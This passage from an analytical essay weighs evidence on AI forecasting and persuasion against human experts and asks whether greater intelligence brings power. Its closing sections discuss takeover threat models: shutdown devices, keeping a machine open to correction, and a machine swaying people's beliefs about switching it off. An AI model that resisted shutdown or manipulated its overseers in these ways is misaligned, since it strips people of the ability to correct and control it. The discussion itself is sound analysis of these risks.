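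A more informative test is whether AI stops improving when it reaches the level of superforecasters. GPT-4.5 scored 0.101, and the best models were improving by about 0.016 a year. A later report, the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, extended the trend and projected that AI would catch up in November 2026, give or take about a year. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found several AI systems level with superforecasters but not clearly ahead of them. It also said that AI might still exceed their accuracy.

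The comparison has weaknesses. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that ForecastBench compares improving AI systems with human forecasts from a single round in 2024. In *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, it adds that most of the questions with known answers are short-range. The company has an interest in the result, but both points are fair.

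Live contests avoid the problem of old human forecasts. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots on the forecasting site Metaculus. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, and chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94 per cent of the time if the teams were equally good. They had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still did better individually than every bot. AI systems came first, second and fifth in the summer Metaculus Cup, which hundreds of people entered, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

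Prediction markets, where people bet on events, are another possible measure of the limit. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared 527 human and AI forecasters on ForecastBench with the market prices they had been able to see, and none reliably beat those prices. The prices may have been close to the best possible forecasts, or the forecasters may have shared the market's mistakes.

If AI systems can make money by betting against the market, its prices could be more accurate. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) reports that the founder of a forecasting company told him his AI had turned $35 into about $2 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months, and Alexander believes him. That is the same as doubling the money nearly 16 times in a row. If a million traders repeatedly staked everything on fair coin tosses, about 18 would do as well by luck. The claim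 is therefore weak evidence that AI can beat the market, unless the AI made its money from many small bets or other people's AI systems can do the same.

The results so far are consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, but they do not yet favour it over its rival, because a system that will overtake people must first match them. If the best AI scores stay near 0.08 for several years while developers keep trying to improve them, irreducible error will be a good explanation. At the earlier rate of progress, the scores would fall to about 0.065 within a year.

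Sotala gives reasons to expect more room. Tetlock studied political experts for fifteen years and found that their long-range forecasts were no better than those of newspaper readers. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded that long-range political forecasting was impossible. In Tetlock's later tournaments, which asked about events in the nearer future, superforecasters were more accurate 300 days ahead than other participants were 100 days ahead. This shows that ordinary forecasters were well short of the limit on shorter-range forecasts, though Kahneman and Klein may still be right about long-range ones.

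Superforecasters also have limits that machines need not share. According to research that Sotala cites, people's mental simulations typically involve about three causes and six steps. An AI could track many more causes, model their interactions with explicit rules, and correct those rules when a forecast failed. Even small refinements help, since superforecasters' predictions became less accurate when researchers rounded them to the nearest 5 per cent.

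People also need clear and rapid feedback to become experts. Weather forecasters, chess masters and livestock judges get it and become good at their work, while stockbrokers and intelligence analysts often don't. AI developers can partly make up for a lack of feedback by asking a system to forecast a past event using only information available beforehand, then repeating the exercise with different instructions. But *AI forecasting in 2026* warns that information about the outcome often leaks into such exercises. Past claims of superhuman forecasting that relied on them are therefore hard to trust.

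### Persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) examines persuasion, the other skill at which people are supposedly near the limit, using 18,978 conversations involving 6,923 people. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a statement about British policy from 0 to 100. They then chatted by text, typically for 14 minutes, with a person or an AI that tried to persuade them, and rated the statement again. The researchers didn't tell them whether their partner was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

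The human persuaders ranged from random members of the public to debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows the shift in agreement compared with the control group, and AI's lead over each group of persuaders.

| Human persuaders | Shift (points) | AI's lead (points) |
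|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top tenth of an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

During the coaching, the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They improved slightly, but chance could explain the improvement. None of the 318 estimates for individual persuaders was above the AI average.

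The AI wrote 294 words per message, almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. It also made fewer checkable claims per conversation, about 12 instead of 37. Across all the groups, persuaders who made more claims changed more minds, whether or not the claims were true.

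Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people are slow, but say this is irrelevant in most areas, with chess as an exception. Persuasion by text is evidently another. At equal speed, the AI was no better than the best people, which supports their view that human skill in argument is hard to beat, but a superintelligence would have no reason to limit itself to human typing speed.

More speed probably has a limited effect here, because the listener has to read everything. The unrestricted AI made three times as many claims as the restricted one and gained 4.2 points. If the gain depends on the logarithm of the number of claims, another 4.2 points would take about 114 claims. That is nearly 6,000 words, which most people would need about 25 minutes to read. This is a rough calculation from two results, and better arguments might achieve more than additional ones.

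Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether AI could persuade people to donate money. Each participant had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation four and a half months later. The effects on political attitudes also faded. Among people who answered again after five to ten months, AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 to 0.4.

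These results contradict the general claim that people are near the limit of persuasion, at least in text conversations between strangers. But they leave open Narayanan and Kapoor's more specific prediction that AI would not be much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Narayanan and Kapoor had already criticised an earlier study in which people could give £20 to charity, because people often do this willingly. A study with only £1 at stake is an even weaker test. The evidence so far does not show whether AI could talk someone into emptying a bank account more easily than an experienced swindler could.

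### From intelligence to power

The ladder's third claim is that more intelligence brings more power. Narayanan and Kapoor think debates about AI should be about power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. Like Vinding, they think human power comes from knowledge and technology rather than better brains. They see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people acting with its help, since AI is also a technology that people use.

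*AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that this is true by construction, because any improvement in AI then counts as an improvement in the people who use it. In chess, the person in such a team no longer contributes to the choice of moves. That seems right about ability, but it doesn't settle who has the power. Someone who merely passes on an engine's moves can still resign the game or switch the engine off. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, in which Narayanan and Kapoor restate their view, stresses that many limits on AI's power lie outside the system. For example, a program that finds an excellent investment can't buy it unless somebody gives the program access to money.

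Davis objects that Bostrom treats a superintelligence as practically omnipotent. As he reads Bostrom, it could outwit eight billion people united against it and, if friendly, could nearly eliminate the danger from asteroids, supervolcanoes, pandemics and wars. Davis finds no argument that intelligence alone could do all this. Bensinger, replying for MIRI, says that Bostrom never claims omnipotence and doesn't need to, since humans have a decisive advantage over chimpanzees even though they can't stop a supervolcano.

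Bensinger is right that an advantage can be decisive without being unlimited. But in many projects, thinking takes up very little of the time. Moderna's scientists settled the design of their Covid-19 vaccine in two days in January 2020. American regulators authorised it eleven months later, after the company had tested it in a trial of about 30,000 volunteers and built up production. A mind that designed the same vaccine in a second would have saved two days. To save much more, it would have had to predict the trial results so reliably that regulators no longer required the trials, or find a faster way to run them.

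### Small advantages in a contest

The value of a small advantage depends heavily on whether anybody is competing. Noah Lyles won the 2024 Olympic 100 metres final by beating Kishane Thompson by five thousandths of a second, a margin that would have made no difference if he had been running for a bus.

Small advantages also add up when a contest has many rounds. Suppose two sides each start with 100 chips, the winner of each round takes one chip from the loser, and they play until one side has none left. A side that wins 51 per cent of the rounds will win the contest 98 per cent of the time. By contrast, someone who does 51 jobs in the time others take to do 50 is only 2 per cent more productive.

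The result also depends on what each side starts with. If the side that wins a share p of the rounds has n chips, and its opponent has many more,

chance of winning the contest ≈ 1 − ((1 − p) / p)ⁿ

| Share of rounds the more skilful side wins | 100 chips against 100 | 10 against 1,000 | 1 against 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 98% | 33% | 4% |
| 55% | Over 99.9% | 87% | 18% |
| 60% | Over 99.9% | 98% | 33% |

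A slightly more intelligent newcomer with few resources will therefore usually lose to a rich opponent, because it can't survive a run of bad luck, but a much more intelligent one will often win from the same start. This gives some support to both Davis and Bensinger, who disagree partly about how large the advantage would be.

Political campaigns also depend on both skill and resources. An AI slightly more persuasive than its rivals could decide a close election. But Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the number of people a message reaches usually varies much more than its persuasiveness. A campaign with worse arguments could win by talking to ten times as many voters.

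The game with chips also depends on the weaker side continuing to play by the same rules. People who were losing to a machine could join forces, refuse to deal with it or cut off its power. Davis suggests that every such machine have a built-in device that shuts it down on a signal and that the machine cannot access. He would also leave power grids and nuclear weapons to well-understood conventional programs. MIRI answers that a shutdown button is not enough unless engineers also solve other problems, such as keeping a machine open to correction while it changes its own program.

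People's beliefs also affect whether anybody sends the signal, and the machine may be able to influence those beliefs. The persuasion experiments are only weak evidence that it could. They show that AI can change strangers' opinions about policy for a while, but none of the participants was guarding anything or had a reason to distrust the other side.
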